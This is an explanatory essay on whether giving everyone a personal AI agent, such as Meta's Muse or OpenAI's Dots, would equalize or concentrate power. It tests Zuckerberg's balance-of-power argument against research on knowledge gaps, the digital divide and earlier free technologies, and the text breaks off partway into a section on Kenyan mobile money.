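# Does giving everyone a personal AI agent equalize or concentrate power?

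## The claim that personal agents for everyone keep power balanced

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, carrying out tasks such as buying, writing, applying for jobs and negotiating. In September 2026, two of the largest AI developers, Meta and OpenAI, began offering such agents to the public. Some developers, Meta most openly, claim that giving everyone a capable agent will maintain a balance of power, meaning that people will check one another and no person, company, government or AI system will be able to impose its will on the rest unchecked. But agents could concentrate power further if people get agents of very different strength, use them with different skill, and rent them all from the same few companies.

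### What the agents do in late 2026

A chatbot can answer questions or help draft an email, but it leaves its user to act on the result. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it without step-by-step instructions.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released its agent, Muse, to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's examples include selling a car for more money and lowering a bill. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) also lists ordering groceries and calling customer service. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase.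 Meta says it is free for most of what people need, with paid plans for those who want more.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 29 September with Dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. At first only subscribers paying $100 a month could have a dot. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan on 2 December. Users will soon be able to run several at once, according to *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026).

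These are errands, and the descriptions come mostly from the companies selling the service. The claim about power concerns something much stronger.

### Zuckerberg's argument

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, developed the claim over about a year. His July 2025 memo, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, promised everyone a "superintelligence", meaning an AI system beyond human capacity, to help them reach their own goals, but it didn't mention people checking one another. By 28 July 2026, he had made the argument about the balance of power in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay published on 10 August, presented the full version. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said his motive was that centralization worries him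 more than any of the specific risks other people talk about.

The essay is part product vision and part policy program. The argument inside it, put in order, goes roughly like this:

1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. It would have to put some values ahead of others.
2. If a few individuals, businesses or governments hold the power of superintelligence, or an AI system holds it itself, everyone else does worse.
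3. People and institutions with competing interests naturally check one another, as they do in markets and democracies.
4. If everyone has a superintelligent agent, everyone has the means to take part in that checking.
5. The agents will pursue their users' goals, because people will not trust or adopt agents that work against them.
6. Therefore distributing superintelligence to everyone creates a balance of power that favors individuals, and this balance is what keeps people safe.

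The point about conflicting values is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the claim that if everyone has an agent, everyone can check everyone else, which Zuckerberg supports with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. If only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, the agents would make every system more secure. A single business with superintelligence would outcompete all others, while a world in which everyone had it would be more dynamic and more broadly prosperous.

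All three compare one person having the technology with everyone having it equally. They skip the case in between, where everyone has a lawyer but some people have a much better one, or forty of them. That case deserves the most attention because litigation already works roughly that way. Anyone may hire a lawyer, and the imbalance Zuckerberg deplores comes from differences in how good the lawyers are and how many hours clients can pay for. Winning a lawsuit depends on doing better than the other side, so giving each party a superintelligent lawyer produces fairness only if the two lawyers are close to equal.

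Zuckerberg drops the assumption of equality when he discusses cybersecurity. He writes that society must ensure that defenders always have more power and resources than the people they keep in check. He expects them to have this advantage because they will own more compute (the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems) and can therefore get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". That is a reasonable plan for security, but by the same reasoning, giving two litigants the same model does not make them equal if one has more compute.

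The business example is better evidence for prosperity than for balance, because a thousand new companies can all create value while the largest company stays far ahead of them.

Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to proposals to hold AI back. He thinks restricting what individuals can use leads to centralization, and that the most dangerous outcome is labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. This is a strong objection to a lab withholding a model from the public while using it in-house, because the lab then gains power over everyone else. It is a much weaker objection to limits that also bind the labs, such as a rule that nobody may train a stronger system before passing a safety test. Zuckerberg also makes exceptions. He supports export controls on chips, which slow foreign labs, and he would give the US government early versions of new models and perhaps a period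 of advantage in using them.

Casey Newton, a technology columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at the rival lab Anthropic, raises a different objection in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He writes that Zuckerberg has redefined AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when the prior problem is whether anyone can control the systems. Newton says the essay doesn't explain how a balance of power would deal with a harm that people cannot recover from, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg does discuss biological risk, and proposes limiting the physical production of harmful materials, speeding up cures, and adjusting the strategy if harmful examples emerge. Adjusting the strategy would do little good if the first harmful example were such a pandemic.

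### Three different balances

Zuckerberg uses "balance of power" for at least three relations and switches between them without saying so. The first is between individuals, as in the lawyer example. The second is between individuals and institutions. He describes people checking businesses and governments, and warns that if his rivals lead, power will tilt toward "larger institutions over individuals". The third is between everyone who uses AI, including institutions, and the few companies that own the models and the data centers.

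Personal agents can equalize power in one relationship while concentrating it in another. Suppose every citizen gets one agent and every insurance company gets ten thousand. Citizens may be more equal to one another than ever before, but the insurers have gained power relative to all of them. Or suppose agents become so good that a tenant can match a landlord's legal department. Individuals have then gained power relative to institutions, but the owner of the servers that run both agents may have gained power relative to both tenant and landlord.

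Meta's essay gives the least attention to the balance of power between users and owners. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, points out that Zuckerberg proposes distributing models and applications but does not address who owns the computing infrastructure. Four companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and Meta is trying to catch up with them. Goodman slightly overstates the omission, since Zuckerberg does want several frontier labs with different values to check one another. He also wants labs and cloud companies to commit most of their compute to people's own goals, even if AI systems begin to improve themselves. But these are promises about how the owners will use their compute, and they would not change who owns it. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguishes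 a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt add, in an article for the Lowy Institute, that Meta could expand its users' capabilities and its own institutional power at the same time.

### Better off, or more powerful

A person is better off when they have more than they had before, but their power relative to other people also depends on what those people have. The $300 refund makes the television's owner better off whether or not the neighbors get one too. If every applicant's agent improves their job application by the same amount, however, the employer still hires one person, probably the same one it would have hired without the agents.

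Most of the benefits that Zuckerberg lists could make billions of people better off without changing who can impose their will on whom. He describes a patient tutor with a PhD in every subject, help with health and finances, and recipes for baking with his daughter. Such gains sometimes make people a little more independent. Someone with savings can turn down a bad job, and someone who finally understands a lease can refuse to sign it. But it would take a separate argument to show that this independence checks anyone powerful.

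### Add, multiply or replace

Even if every agent were identical, the effect on inequality would depend on how the agent combined with its user's own ability. Suppose Ana can do 20 units of work a week on her own and Ben can do 80, and both then get the same agent. Without the agent, the relative gap between them is 4 to 1 and the absolute gap is 60 units.

| What the agent does | Ana | Ben | Relative gap | Absolute gap |
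|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no agent) | 20 | 80 | 4 to 1 | 60 |
| Adds 100 to each | 120 | 180 | 1.5 to 1 | 60 |
| Multiplies each by 5 | 100 | 400 | 4 to 1 | 300 |
| Replaces their own ability | 200 | 200 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

When an agent does its own work alongside the user's, it adds the same amount to anyone's output. Ana's output rises sixfold and Ben's slightly more than doubles, but Ben stays 60 units ahead. When the agent's output depends on what the user brings to it, such as a well-chosen goal or an eye for mistakes, it multiplies the user's output. Ana then produces five times as much as before, which is more than Ben used to produce alone, but the gap between them grows from 60 units to 300. When the agent does the whole job, the user's ability no longer affects the result, and the gap closes.

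If the two abilities are *a* and *b*, adding *c* to each doesn't change the difference *b* − *a* but moves the ratio (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *c*) closer to 1. Multiplying each by *k* doesn't change the ratio but increases the difference to *k*(*b* − *a*). A real agent may well do some of both. One that multiplied each person's work by 5 and then added 100 would raise Ana from 20 to 200 and Ben from 80 to 500. The ratio between them would fall from 4 to 2.5 while the difference rose from 60 to 300, so observers could truthfully report that AI was either narrowing or widening the gap, depending on which measure they used.

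Which gap matters depends on what Ana and Ben are doing. If they split a fixed sum in proportion to their output, their shares depend on the ratio between them. Ana gets 20% without agents, 40% when agents add to each person's output, 20% when they multiply it, and 50% when they replace it. If the person with the higher output takes everything, Ben wins in every case except replacement, where they tie. If a buyer pays them by the unit, the absolute gap in output determines the gap in their incomes, and Ben can spend his extra income on further advantages.

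Ben might spend it on more agents. Suppose he pays for three while Ana has one, in the table's most equalizing case, where the agent entirely replaces its user's ability. If the agents' work adds up, Ben does 600 units to Ana's 200, and the whole difference comes from money rather than skill.

### Where equal agents stop being equal

The table assumed that everyone has one agent and that all the agents are identical. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes how that assumption can fail. It uses the title phrase for disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from differences in three dimensions: the availability, quality and quantity of agents.

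An agent is structurally available to people if a company offers it where they live, the law permits it and the necessary infrastructure exists. Muse launched only in the United States, so it was unavailable to people elsewhere. People must also be able to use the agent, which depends on its price, its language and their own digital literacy. Sharp and colleagues add that people with access to an AI model may still lack a working agent, because an agent also needs software around the model that lets it plan and act. In late August 2026 they still described capable agents as difficult to use. Eleven days later Meta launched Muse with the promise that there was "no learning curve", so agents may be quickly becoming easier to use, at least for simple errands.

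Quality is how capable a single agent is. It depends on the intelligence of the underlying model, speed, reliability, the tools and data the agent can reach, and its disposition, such as how hard it bargains. These need not improve together. Cheaper models may give everyone a clever agent while banks and software platforms still decide whose agents may connect to their systems. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and access to tools to matter most for inequality, because intelligence determines which complex tasks an agent can manage and access to tools determines whether it can act or only advise.

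Quantity is how many agents one party can run. Many agents can try many approaches to a problem at once, and Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents helped more on harder tasks. Several weaker agents may even outperform a single better one. But each added agent can contribute much less when the agents are similar and duplicate one another's output, so the assumption that three agents triple Ben's work is an upper estimate for many tasks. He would do better with three agents that differed from one another.

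Sharp and colleagues give two reasons for treating agents differently from earlier cases of unequal technology. The first is "scalable delegation". A person has to operate ordinary tools and can use only so many in a day, whereas running many agents in parallel is closer to directing a workforce. Rich people and large firms could already delegate by hiring, but agents reduce both the cost and the need to recruit and manage a person for each additional pair of hands. The second reason is that agents can compete directly, negotiating, bidding and planning against each other at machine speed. The outcome may then depend on which agent is stronger, where it once depended on the people involved.

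Of these dimensions, Meta's essay makes a firm promise only about availability. Zuckerberg commits Meta to free versions that billions of people can reach. People who want more compute will pay for it through an auction, so quality and quantity can vary with what a person is able to spend. The claim could still hold. Sharp and colleagues allow that where the gains from a stronger model taper off, a good-enough agent may serve for most everyday purposes. They also think widely available agents could help people with little money most of all, by filling in forms and pursuing benefits that they are entitled to but never claim. Their paper offers a framework, however, and reports no measurements. They would like researchers to measure, among other things, the use of agents by income group, the gap in test scores between free and premium agents, and the results when a stronger agent faces a weaker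 one.

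## Who takes up a technology that is free to all

A free AI agent can help people check the powerful only if they start using it and keep using it. Zuckerberg assumes they will, since he treats offering everyone an agent as if everyone would then have one. But free things have often gone mostly to people who were already doing well, and the exceptions suggest what an agent would need to do differently.

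### The knowledge gap

Around 1950, organizers in Cincinnati ran a campaign to teach the city's adults about the United Nations. The people it reached were mostly better educated, younger and male, and they needed it least. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that this is the normal result of publicity. According to their "knowledge gap" hypothesis, when the media put out more information on a subject, less educated people still learn something, but people of higher socioeconomic status learn faster, so the gap tends to grow. They limited the claim to public affairs and science, and did not expect it to hold for subjects with their own keen audiences, such as sports or lawn care.

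Their most striking evidence came from polls that asked Americans whether people would reach the moon. In 1949, under 20% of the college-educated thought so, and by 1965 over 80% did. Among people with only a grade-school education, just 38% thought so by 1965. The gap therefore grew from less than 20 points to more than 40. Belief is an imperfect measure of knowledge, since nobody in 1949 could know that the moon landing would happen. The wording of the question also varied, and the college-educated group included more young people by 1965.

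Tichenor and colleagues also looked at a 1959 newspaper strike, during which a researcher gave an 11-question current-events test to people in the affected community and in a nearby one that still had its daily paper. College-educated people outscored high-school graduates by 1.08 questions in the community with a paper and by only 0.44 in the one without. Both groups scored lower in the strike community, and the gap was smaller there because the college-educated scored lower by more. The communities differed in other ways, and nobody had tested them before the strike, so the result is only suggestive.

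The paper gave five reasons for the gap. Better-educated people read and understand more easily. They already know more about the subject, so they notice and understand news about it. They know more people to discuss it with. They are more likely to seek out such news, and people tend to accept and remember what fits their existing views. Finally, most of this news appeared in newspapers, which were written for educated readers.

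To test the role of prior knowledge, researchers had 600 residents of Minneapolis and St. Paul read science articles and recall their content. Education predicted understanding better for topics that newspapers had already covered heavily. This held in all four comparisons, but the differences were modest, and they were not statistically significant for the first article each person read.

Most of these advantages would carry over to an agent. Someone who writes clearly, knows what a lease should contain and has a friend who already uses the agent will find it easier to get started. Of these factors, the supplier has the most control over the medium. Tichenor and colleagues thought television might be a "knowledge leveler" because watching it depended less on education than reading a newspaper did.

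Later studies have found that educated people know more, but their results differ on whether publicity widens the gap. Hwang and Jeong (2009) pooled 71 results from 46 studies in a meta-analysis. According to a blog post, *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010), they found a consistent, moderate correlation between education and knowledge, but the gap did not grow over time or with more publicity.

By contrast, Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, found support for the widening effect in studies published between 1966 and 2018. Print and especially online media appeared to increase the gap. Television, which Tichenor and colleagues had hoped would narrow the gap, kept it about the same. If media differ this much, an average across all of them could hide the effect, which might explain part of the disagreement.

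A gap can also widen while everyone gains. *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment* (2006), which analyzes more than three dozen American opinion surveys, reports that more media coverage raised knowledge at every level of education, but that educated people learned disproportionately more from newspapers.

### Choosing a source and learning from it

Less-educated people might know less because they don't see the information or because they get less out of it when they do. The difference matters a lot for agents, because a company can give everyone an agent much more easily than it can teach everyone to use it.

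Wirz, de León and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, separated the two explanations by combining surveys with the browsing records of 403 people in Switzerland and 471 in Germany at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. People with less education read less online news, both in general and about COVID. They also knew less about where the virus came from, though not about how severe it was. But they learned more from the COVID news they saw than better-educated people did. The paper concludes that knowledge gaps come mainly from what people choose to read.

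Getting people to look for information may not be enough to close the knowledge gap. *The Knowledge Gap in a High-Choice Media Environment* (Ulloa, Leonard and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in Germany in which researchers randomly assigned people to receive verbal encouragement, a financial incentive or neither. They asked the first two groups to look up child support, the energy transition and cannabis legalization online. The encouragement evened out how much people searched, but the gains in knowledge still went mostly to people who started with more education or civic knowledge. In an exploratory analysis, these people seemed better at navigating search results.

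The two findings are compatible if skill matters most when people have to direct their own search for information. Someone who reads a news article gets facts that a journalist has selected and explained. Someone who searches has to think of a query, choose among the results and notice when an answer is poor. The pandemic was also an unusual subject, because nearly everyone had a reason to pay attention. *Knowledge acquisition gaps*, a small experiment with 123 South Koreans, fits the explanation about skill. Well-educated participants understood the news equally well in a newspaper and online, while less-educated ones learned more from the newspaper, where an editor had put the stories in order.

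A chatbot, like a search engine, waits for a question. An agent that acts without being asked could reduce how much the user has to steer. In OpenAI's example of the television refund, the owner didn't need to know that the store matched lower prices, or to remember to check. An agent could also find unclaimed benefits, which a family can't ask about if it has never heard of them. Meta describes Muse as helping people "proactively" and suggesting ideas. This ability to act unasked is the best reason in the research on knowledge gaps to expect agents to equalize more than earlier online tools did.

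However, the benefit begins only after someone has set up the agent and given it access to their email or accounts, which some people will do sooner than others. An agent's unprompted suggestions may also follow its user's existing interests. People once hoped that social media users who did not look for news would come across it by accident. Merten, Metoui and colleagues tested this in *News Won’t Find Me?* with tracking data from 413 people in the Netherlands and found that those with more interest in politics encountered more news on Facebook. An agent that learns from past requests could likewise suggest investments mainly to people who already ask about them.

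AI seems to reach more people when they don't have to ask for it. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that about half of US adults use chatbots, while 60% read AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Reading a summary requires much less of a person than handing over a task, so the comparison shows only how far a default can extend AI's reach.

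### Free courses from Harvard and MIT

Between 2012 and 2014, Harvard and MIT offered 68 free online courses and modules on edX, a teaching platform. Advocates said such courses would "democratize education". More than a million people worldwide took part. *Democratizing Education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) examined 164,198 of them who lived in the United States, were aged 13 to 69, and had given an address that could be matched to a neighborhood of about 1,500 people.

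The typical participant lived in a neighborhood where the median household income was $69,641, about $12,000 above the national average for neighborhoods. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the difference was about $23,000. Each additional $20,000 of neighborhood income was associated with 27% higher odds of taking part (the chance of taking part divided by the chance of not taking part). Each additional year of average education in the neighborhood was associated with 69% higher odds. Among teenagers, about three more years of parental education was associated with roughly triple the odds.

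Differences were much smaller once people had entered a course. Across all ages, an increase in neighborhood income of about $30,500 was associated with 44% higher odds of taking part but, among participants, only 6% higher odds of earning a certificate. Teenagers were again the exception. Among otherwise similar teenagers in the same course, those with a college-educated parent had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate as those whose parents had no degree.

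So most of the inequality arose when people decided whether to take part, as it did with COVID news. Hansen and Reich use the sociologist Paul Attewell's distinction between two digital divides, one in access to technology and one in how people use it. They count enrollment as access, although the courses were free and anyone with an internet connection could join. Reich had earlier found a similar pattern with free wikis, websites that a class can write together. Affluent schools were more likely to create them and to use them for collaborative problem-solving, while schools serving low-income students more often used them to deliver the teacher's material.

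The course data can't establish that free courses increased inequality. Hansen and Reich did not measure what participants would have learned without the courses, and a student from a poor neighborhood may have gained more from a certificate than a student from a rich one. They say their findings look more like a "rising tide", in which everyone gains but the gap widens, than like a closing gap. They also name a case in which the gap seems to have narrowed.

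### Why *Sesame Street* was different

*Sesame Street*, an American children's television program, began in November 1969 with the aim of preparing disadvantaged children for school. At first only about two-thirds of Americans lived where they could receive it. Many of its stations broadcast on UHF, a band of frequencies whose signals traveled less far, and only 54% of homes with a television had a set that could receive UHF.

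Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, used these limits to estimate the effect of *Sesame Street*, which they call the first MOOC (massive open online course). They compared children young enough to watch before starting school with slightly older children, in counties with better and worse reception. Parents who care more about learning might choose to put the program on, but they did not choose where the transmitter stood, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the program's effect.

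The share of households that could receive the program was about 30 percentage points higher in counties with strong reception than in counties with weak reception. That difference raised the share of children in the right school grade for their age by 3.2 percentage points. About 20% of children were behind, so the share behind fell by roughly one-sixth. In a county where people who had not finished high school headed two-thirds of the households, the estimated gain was 5.8 points.

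There are several reasons to be cautious about that second number. Kearney and Levine measured disadvantage by county, not by family. Their estimate also assumes that poorer counties were not catching up for some unrelated reason at the same time, and they had too little data for a precise estimate without that assumption. The abstract of the published version, *Early Childhood Education by Television*, emphasizes gains for boys and does not mention disadvantaged areas. Kearney and Levine found no clear effect on how much schooling the children eventually completed, and the estimated effects on employment and wages were small.

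An experiment at the time gives separate evidence that poor children learned from the program. The Educational Testing Service gave randomly chosen low-income families cable television or a UHF converter and encouraged their children to watch. Their vocabulary test scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which Kearney and Levine equate to about an extra year of learning. Critics pointed out that the encouragement alone might have helped. The experiment also did not compare poor children with rich ones, and Hansen and Reich note early research in which advantaged children watched more and learned at least as much. The case that *Sesame Street* narrowed the gap is fairly good, but it depends mostly on the county comparisons.

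The program's reach probably explains much of its difference from the courses, because when almost everyone takes something up, there is little room for a gap in who chooses it. In 1969, 95% of American households had a television, and a child needed only someone to switch it on. The Educational Testing Service's first experiment failed because so many children in the comparison group watched too. In the American Economic Association interview *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney said that nearly 90% of children in some disadvantaged neighborhoods watched.

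The program also taught letters and numbers, which poor children often had no other way to learn before school. Only 9% of three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds attended preschool in 1970. A child whose parents were already teaching the alphabet had less to gain. A Harvard course, by contrast, probably gave more of an advantage to people who already had a good education, because they were better prepared to follow it.

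Muse has some features of each. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse personal AI*, reports that Muse comes both as its own app and as a chatbot inside existing services, so Meta can put it where people already spend time. Kearney and Levine similarly suggested in The New Republic using the hours that children already spend watching television. But using an agent takes more effort than watching a television program, because people have to decide what the agent may see and what it should do. Automatic enrolment could remove the sign-up step, but people would still have to make those decisions.

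### Who uses AI now

USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports on a US Census Bureau survey from June 2025, published in April 2026, in which 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The share was 40.2% in households earning less than $25,000 and 76.7% in those earning $150,000 or more. It was 29.6% among people who had not finished high school, 46.1% among those with a high school diploma or equivalent, and higher still among those with some college education. Because the question covered the whole household, larger households were more likely to include someone who had used AI, which could exaggerate the difference by income if richer households also tend to be larger.

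Most of this use was light. The most common purpose was finding information, which 35.1% of respondents reported. Only 4.5%, about 12 million people, said they had used AI instead of hiring a person, which is the use closest to Zuckerberg's example of the superintelligent lawyer.

A single survey can't tell us whether the income gap is closing, but some arithmetic helps with what to expect. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to join. Suppose rich and poor households follow the same curve, with the poor some years behind. If the share of poor households using AI at time *t* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*kt*)), where *k* sets the speed, and rich households are *L* years ahead, the odds that a rich household uses AI are always *e*^(*kL*) times the odds for a poor one. In the Census figures this multiple is about 4.9.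 Holding it fixed gives the other two rows of this table, which are illustrations and not forecasts:

| Stage | Under $25,000 | $150,000 or more | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 20.5% | 15.5 points | 4.1 to 1 |
| June 2025 survey | 40.2% | 76.7% | 36.5 points | 1.9 to 1 |
| Late | 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 points | 1.1 to 1 |

The relative gap shrinks throughout, while the absolute gap grows to a peak of about 38 points and then shrinks. The gap in the survey was therefore already close to its widest. If poor households are following the same path, the gap in basic use should soon narrow on its own, but it won't if some of them never take up the technology.

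Chatbot use has been growing fast. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Park's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026), written for Pew, reports that men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, roughly closing an earlier gap, but that men use them more often and women are more skeptical of AI's effect on their lives. The remaining gap would not show up in survey data on only whether people had ever used a chatbot.

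Young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026). They may still use it, since three times as many Americans use chatbots as think AI will benefit society.

Agents are at a much earlier stage than chatbots. On 21 October 2026, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). This took a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*), which is very fast for a new product, but the total is still only about 3% of adults in the two countries. An average of 3.64 billion people worldwide use at least one of Meta's apps each day, and for most of them the barrier is still whether Meta offers Muse where they live.

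At 3%, agents are near the bottom of the adoption curve, where the absolute gap between rich and poor would grow for a while even if poor households were only a few years behind. A widening gap over the next year would therefore be weak evidence against Zuckerberg. The delay could still matter if it recurs with each new technology. Tichenor and colleagues observed that the media tend to drop a scientific subject for newer discoveries before the less educated have caught up. Similarly, poorer households could catch up on chatbots just as richer ones move to agents, and catch up on agents just as richer ones move to whatever follows.

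## What earlier technologies did for people with different skills

Even if poorer households catch up and everyone who wants an agent has one, some people may still get far more out of it than others. Access to telephones, computers and the internet eventually became widespread, and researchers have measured what people with different levels of education and income then gained. Some technologies mainly helped people who already had skills, at least one did almost nothing, and a few seem to have helped poor people most.

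### Three levels of the digital divide

In the 1990s, the phrase "digital divide" mostly meant the gap between people who had a computer and people who didn't. According to the Dutch communication researchers van Deursen and van Dijk, its meaning shifted to internet access once the internet became widespread. Researchers now treat access as the first of three levels of the divide. The second is the difference in people's skills and in how they use the technology, and the third is the difference in what they get out of it, such as a job or a lower price.

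People with equal access to a technology and equal skill in using it can still get unequal results. If two people spend an hour on the same job site and use it equally well, the one with the better résumé will get the interview.

In *Investigating Outcomes of Online Engagement*, van Deursen, van Dijk and Helsper used a representative Dutch survey from 2013 to study who benefits from being online. In *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, van Deursen and Helsper (2015) concluded that people of higher social status benefited more from using the internet, though they did not use it more extensively. Disabled, retired and unemployed people and caregivers benefited least, according to a London School of Economics press release (LSE, 2016).

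A survey like this can't establish that the internet widened the gap, because higher-status people would probably have found better jobs and deals anyway. But it suggests where to look for inequality among people with agents. An agent that fills in forms makes the user's computer skills matter less, so it may shrink the second level of the divide, but it can't improve the work history that goes into those forms.

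### Technology as an amplifier

In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who studied technology projects in poor countries, offers a general explanation for such gaps. He argues that technology multiplies what people already intend and are able to do, but cannot replace intent or ability they lack. Better-off people therefore gain more from it, for three reasons. They can afford better technology, and companies design products for them. They have more education, social skills and useful connections. They are also more likely to use it to get ahead. He attributes this last difference to upbringing and circumstances, since people whose efforts have rarely succeeded learn not to expect much from trying.

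Toyama supports the point about ability with a thought experiment. A university researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village each get a computer with an internet connection and 24 hours to raise as much money as they can for charity. The researcher would raise far more. Since the computers are identical, he says, the difference must come from the people.

That is true, but the researcher would also raise more than the farmer without a computer. To find out whether the computer amplified the difference, we would need to know how much each could raise by knocking on doors. The task also favors the researcher, because fundraising depends heavily on knowing people with money. If the task were to find out what a crop sells for in the next town, the farmer might gain more from the computer.

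Toyama's field evidence comes largely from telecenters, similar to internet cafés, that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages. Supporters hoped telecenters would bring education and medical advice, and one paper suggested they could double village incomes. Most telecenters could not cover their running costs, and many closed within a few years. The main customers of those that stayed open were often educated young men who played games and watched movies. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

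*Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply to Toyama in Boston Review, points out that most projects fail even in Silicon Valley, so a long list of failures in harder conditions is not surprising. This makes the telecenters weaker evidence, but it doesn't explain why the successes depended so much on capable people.

If technology only multiplies ability, its effect matches the row of the earlier table in which Ana and Ben both produce five times as much. Toyama's claim that technology cannot substitute for ability rules out the row in which they end up equal. Agents cast more doubt on this claim than on the rest of his theory, because an agent could write the farmer's fundraising letters, although it couldn't give the farmer the researcher's friends.

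### Broadband in Norway

In the late 1990s, Norway's parliament decided to supply broadband to the whole country at a uniform price, but limited funding and difficult terrain meant that municipalities got it at different times. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) used these delays to estimate how broadband affected workers between 2001 and 2007, comparing changes in wages and employment across Norway's 428 municipalities as it became available. The timing wasn't related to earlier growth in wages or jobs, which makes it more plausible that broadband caused the changes.

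Their estimates for going from no availability to full availability are as follows. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Education | Hourly wage | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | −1.1% | −0.4 points* |
| High school only | −0.8%* | +0.4 points* |
| College degree | +2.0% | +2.3 points |

These changes are small but go in opposite directions. They imply that college graduates' hourly pay advantage over workers without a high school diploma grew from about 30% to about 35%, so a policy of equal access at the same price widened the pay gap.

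Akerman and colleagues think this happened because broadband helped graduates with work such as solving problems and handling information, and took over routine tasks that less educated workers had done. They call their evidence for this explanation suggestive, and it is weaker than their evidence for the wage changes. They also found that companies with many graduates and computers adopted broadband sooner.

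Employers seem to have gained more from broadband than either group of workers. In the short run, skilled workers received only about 20% of the increase in their marginal productivity as higher wages. So even the workers whom broadband made more productive may have become worse off relative to their employers.

### Computers for children

In *Scaling the Digital Divide*, Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez (2014) asked whether giving computers to students in their early secondary years would reduce the gap between rich and poor. Using North Carolina public school records, they tracked the same students before and after they got a home computer, and compared areas where high-speed internet arrived at different times. Math and reading scores fell modestly after the technology arrived.

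According to Duke Today (2010), Vigdor and Ladd concluded that children use a home computer more productively when their parents monitor them well, which is less common in disadvantaged households. They expected programs that expand access to widen the gap in test scores. This was a projection, because the families they studied had mostly obtained computers on their own. It fits Toyama's argument, but here the computer would be amplifying the parents' time and knowledge.

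The One Laptop per Child program gave cheap, sturdy laptops to students in about 40 countries. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) describes a trial in Peru in which a lottery chose 296 of 531 rural primary schools to receive them. The laptops came with about 200 electronic books and 39 applications, and nearly every student in the chosen schools had one by the end of 2009. After 15 months, researchers found no effect on academic performance or enrollment.

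Teachers and students might have needed longer to learn to use the laptops, so *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) followed the schools and their students for ten years. It still found no improvement in test scores, and students were no more likely to finish school or enroll in university. For second-grade exams, the study could rule out a benefit larger than 0.05 standard deviations, about a seventh of the vocabulary gain in the *Sesame Street* experiment. The share of students who advanced to the next grade each year fell by 1 percentage point. Some of the comparison schools received laptops from 2011, which would tend to hide an effect, but the results were the same in the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

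The students got better at using that particular laptop, but only a little better at using ordinary computers. They did not get better at using the internet or at tests of vocabulary, memory and reasoning. Many teachers had attended a training course, but their digital skills did not improve, and they used the laptops only a little more in class.

All the schools were rural, so we can't tell from the trial whether laptops would have done more for richer children. But it shows that even a decade of access can do very little when nobody directs how people use it. Cueto and colleagues note that educational technology has worked better in structured programs, such as guided after-school sessions. An agent, unlike a laptop full of books, might be able to supply some of that guidance itself.

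### Mobile money in Kenya

M-PESA, which began in Kenya in 2007, lets people keep money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. Customers deposit and withdraw cash at local outlets. By the mid-2010s, Kenya had 110,000 of these outlets and about 2,700 cash machines. At least one person in 96% of households used the service. Before M-PESA, city workers sending money to relatives in villages often had to carry the cash there or trust a bus driver with it.

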